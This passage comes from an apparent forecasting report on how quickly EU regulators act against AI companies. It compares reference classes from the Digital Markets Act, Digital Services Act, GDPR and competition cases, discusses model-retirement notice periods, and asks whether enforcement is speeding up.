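| Political pressure | Several governments threaten to act | A powerful government defends the company |

The formula already accounts for emergency powers, so a forecaster should adjust it only if the details of the power matter. A regulator that needs a court's approval, as Ofcom does to block a site, poses less of an immediate threat than one that can issue the order itself. Emergency powers also overlap with obvious harm, because authorities use them when the harm is obvious, so counting both factors in full would overstate the chance.

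A company can switch off a feature in hours, but withdrawing a whole model disrupts the businesses that built on it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises six months for most models, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. A forecaster should therefore start with a much lower probability for withdrawing a model than for switching off a feature.

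Having no EU base exposed OpenAI to Italy's order, but it has helped Clearview AI, which doesn't need European customers.

For the image tool, clear harm and a cheap fix raise the estimate, while the bias towards famous cases should lower it a little, so about 60% seems fair. For the training inquiry, contested harm and an expensive remedy lower it to perhaps 5%. These last adjustments are judgment calls, since eight cases are far too few to show how much weight each factor should get.

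Forecasters should also choose the starting date before they begin. WhatsApp's first change outside Italy came 140 days after Meta's new terms but 23 days after the Commission's objections, so whether it passes the 60-day test depends on the starting date.

### Which past cases are the right comparison?

People who agree on the method can still disagree about the reference class, and for the AI Act forecast each choice of class gives a different m. The table applies the formula over the full 11 months and compares the result with what happened in the pooled cases.

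| Reference class | Median used | Formula, 11 months | Cases decided within 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | 13 months | 44% | 0 of 3 |
| Digital Services Act | 23½ months | 28% | 1 of 12 |
| GDPR, large disputes | 54 months | 13% | At most 1 of 8 |
| Competition | 64 months | 11% | 0 of 5 |

The DSA is comparable in that the Commission enforces it too, and it was also a new law whose first investigations dealt with very large companies. But DSA investigations often concern features that anyone can open and inspect, whereas assessing a model's safety may require technical tests and access to internal documents.

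The Digital Markets Act cases were quick partly because the Commission had spent years studying the same conduct, which it has not done for runaway AI agents. Competition law and the GDPR offer more experience, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require proof of dominance, as competition cases do, or agreement among national authorities, as cross-border GDPR cases do.

A critic could reject all four because the AI Act borrows much from product-safety law, where a regulator can order a recall, and the pooled cases include no recalls. If the Commission treated a model like a faulty product, it might act faster than any of these medians suggest, though it has mentioned a recall only for extreme cases.

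The choice of reference class matters less here than the formula's range of 11% to 44% suggests, because hardly any cases in any class ended within 11 months, as the last column shows. Assuming a constant rate will probably cause a larger error than choosing the wrong class. The choice of class would matter far more for a deadline five years away.

### Is enforcement getting faster?

Old cases are a poor guide if regulators are speeding up. The new GDPR deadlines will apply from April 2027, and the EU's General Court spent ten months less on the average competition case in 2025 than in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

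More enforcement activity doesn't always mean quicker decisions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the DSA between May and the autumn of that year, most of them about protecting minors online. The four pornography cases among them are all still open.

Slower DSA cases from the same period as Temu's are still open, so finished cases alone would show an improvement even if the Commission worked at the same speed. This could explain why, of the three cases that ended in fines, Temu's was the last to open and the quickest to finish.

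Political pressure could slow decisions. The Centre for Future Generations warned that the EU's digital rules were under threat even as enforcement grew, and Fortune notes that recent fines on American companies have angered President Trump. Lawmakers have already postponed part of the AI Act. A forecaster who expects better staffing to speed up decisions should also consider that the Commission may choose to wait.

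The companies' release pace is also changing. The gaps between Opus releases averaged 89 days across the four versions from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and 57 days over the next four gaps. To keep the number of releases per case constant, the Commission would have had to cut the median length of its DSA cases from 23½ months to about 15.
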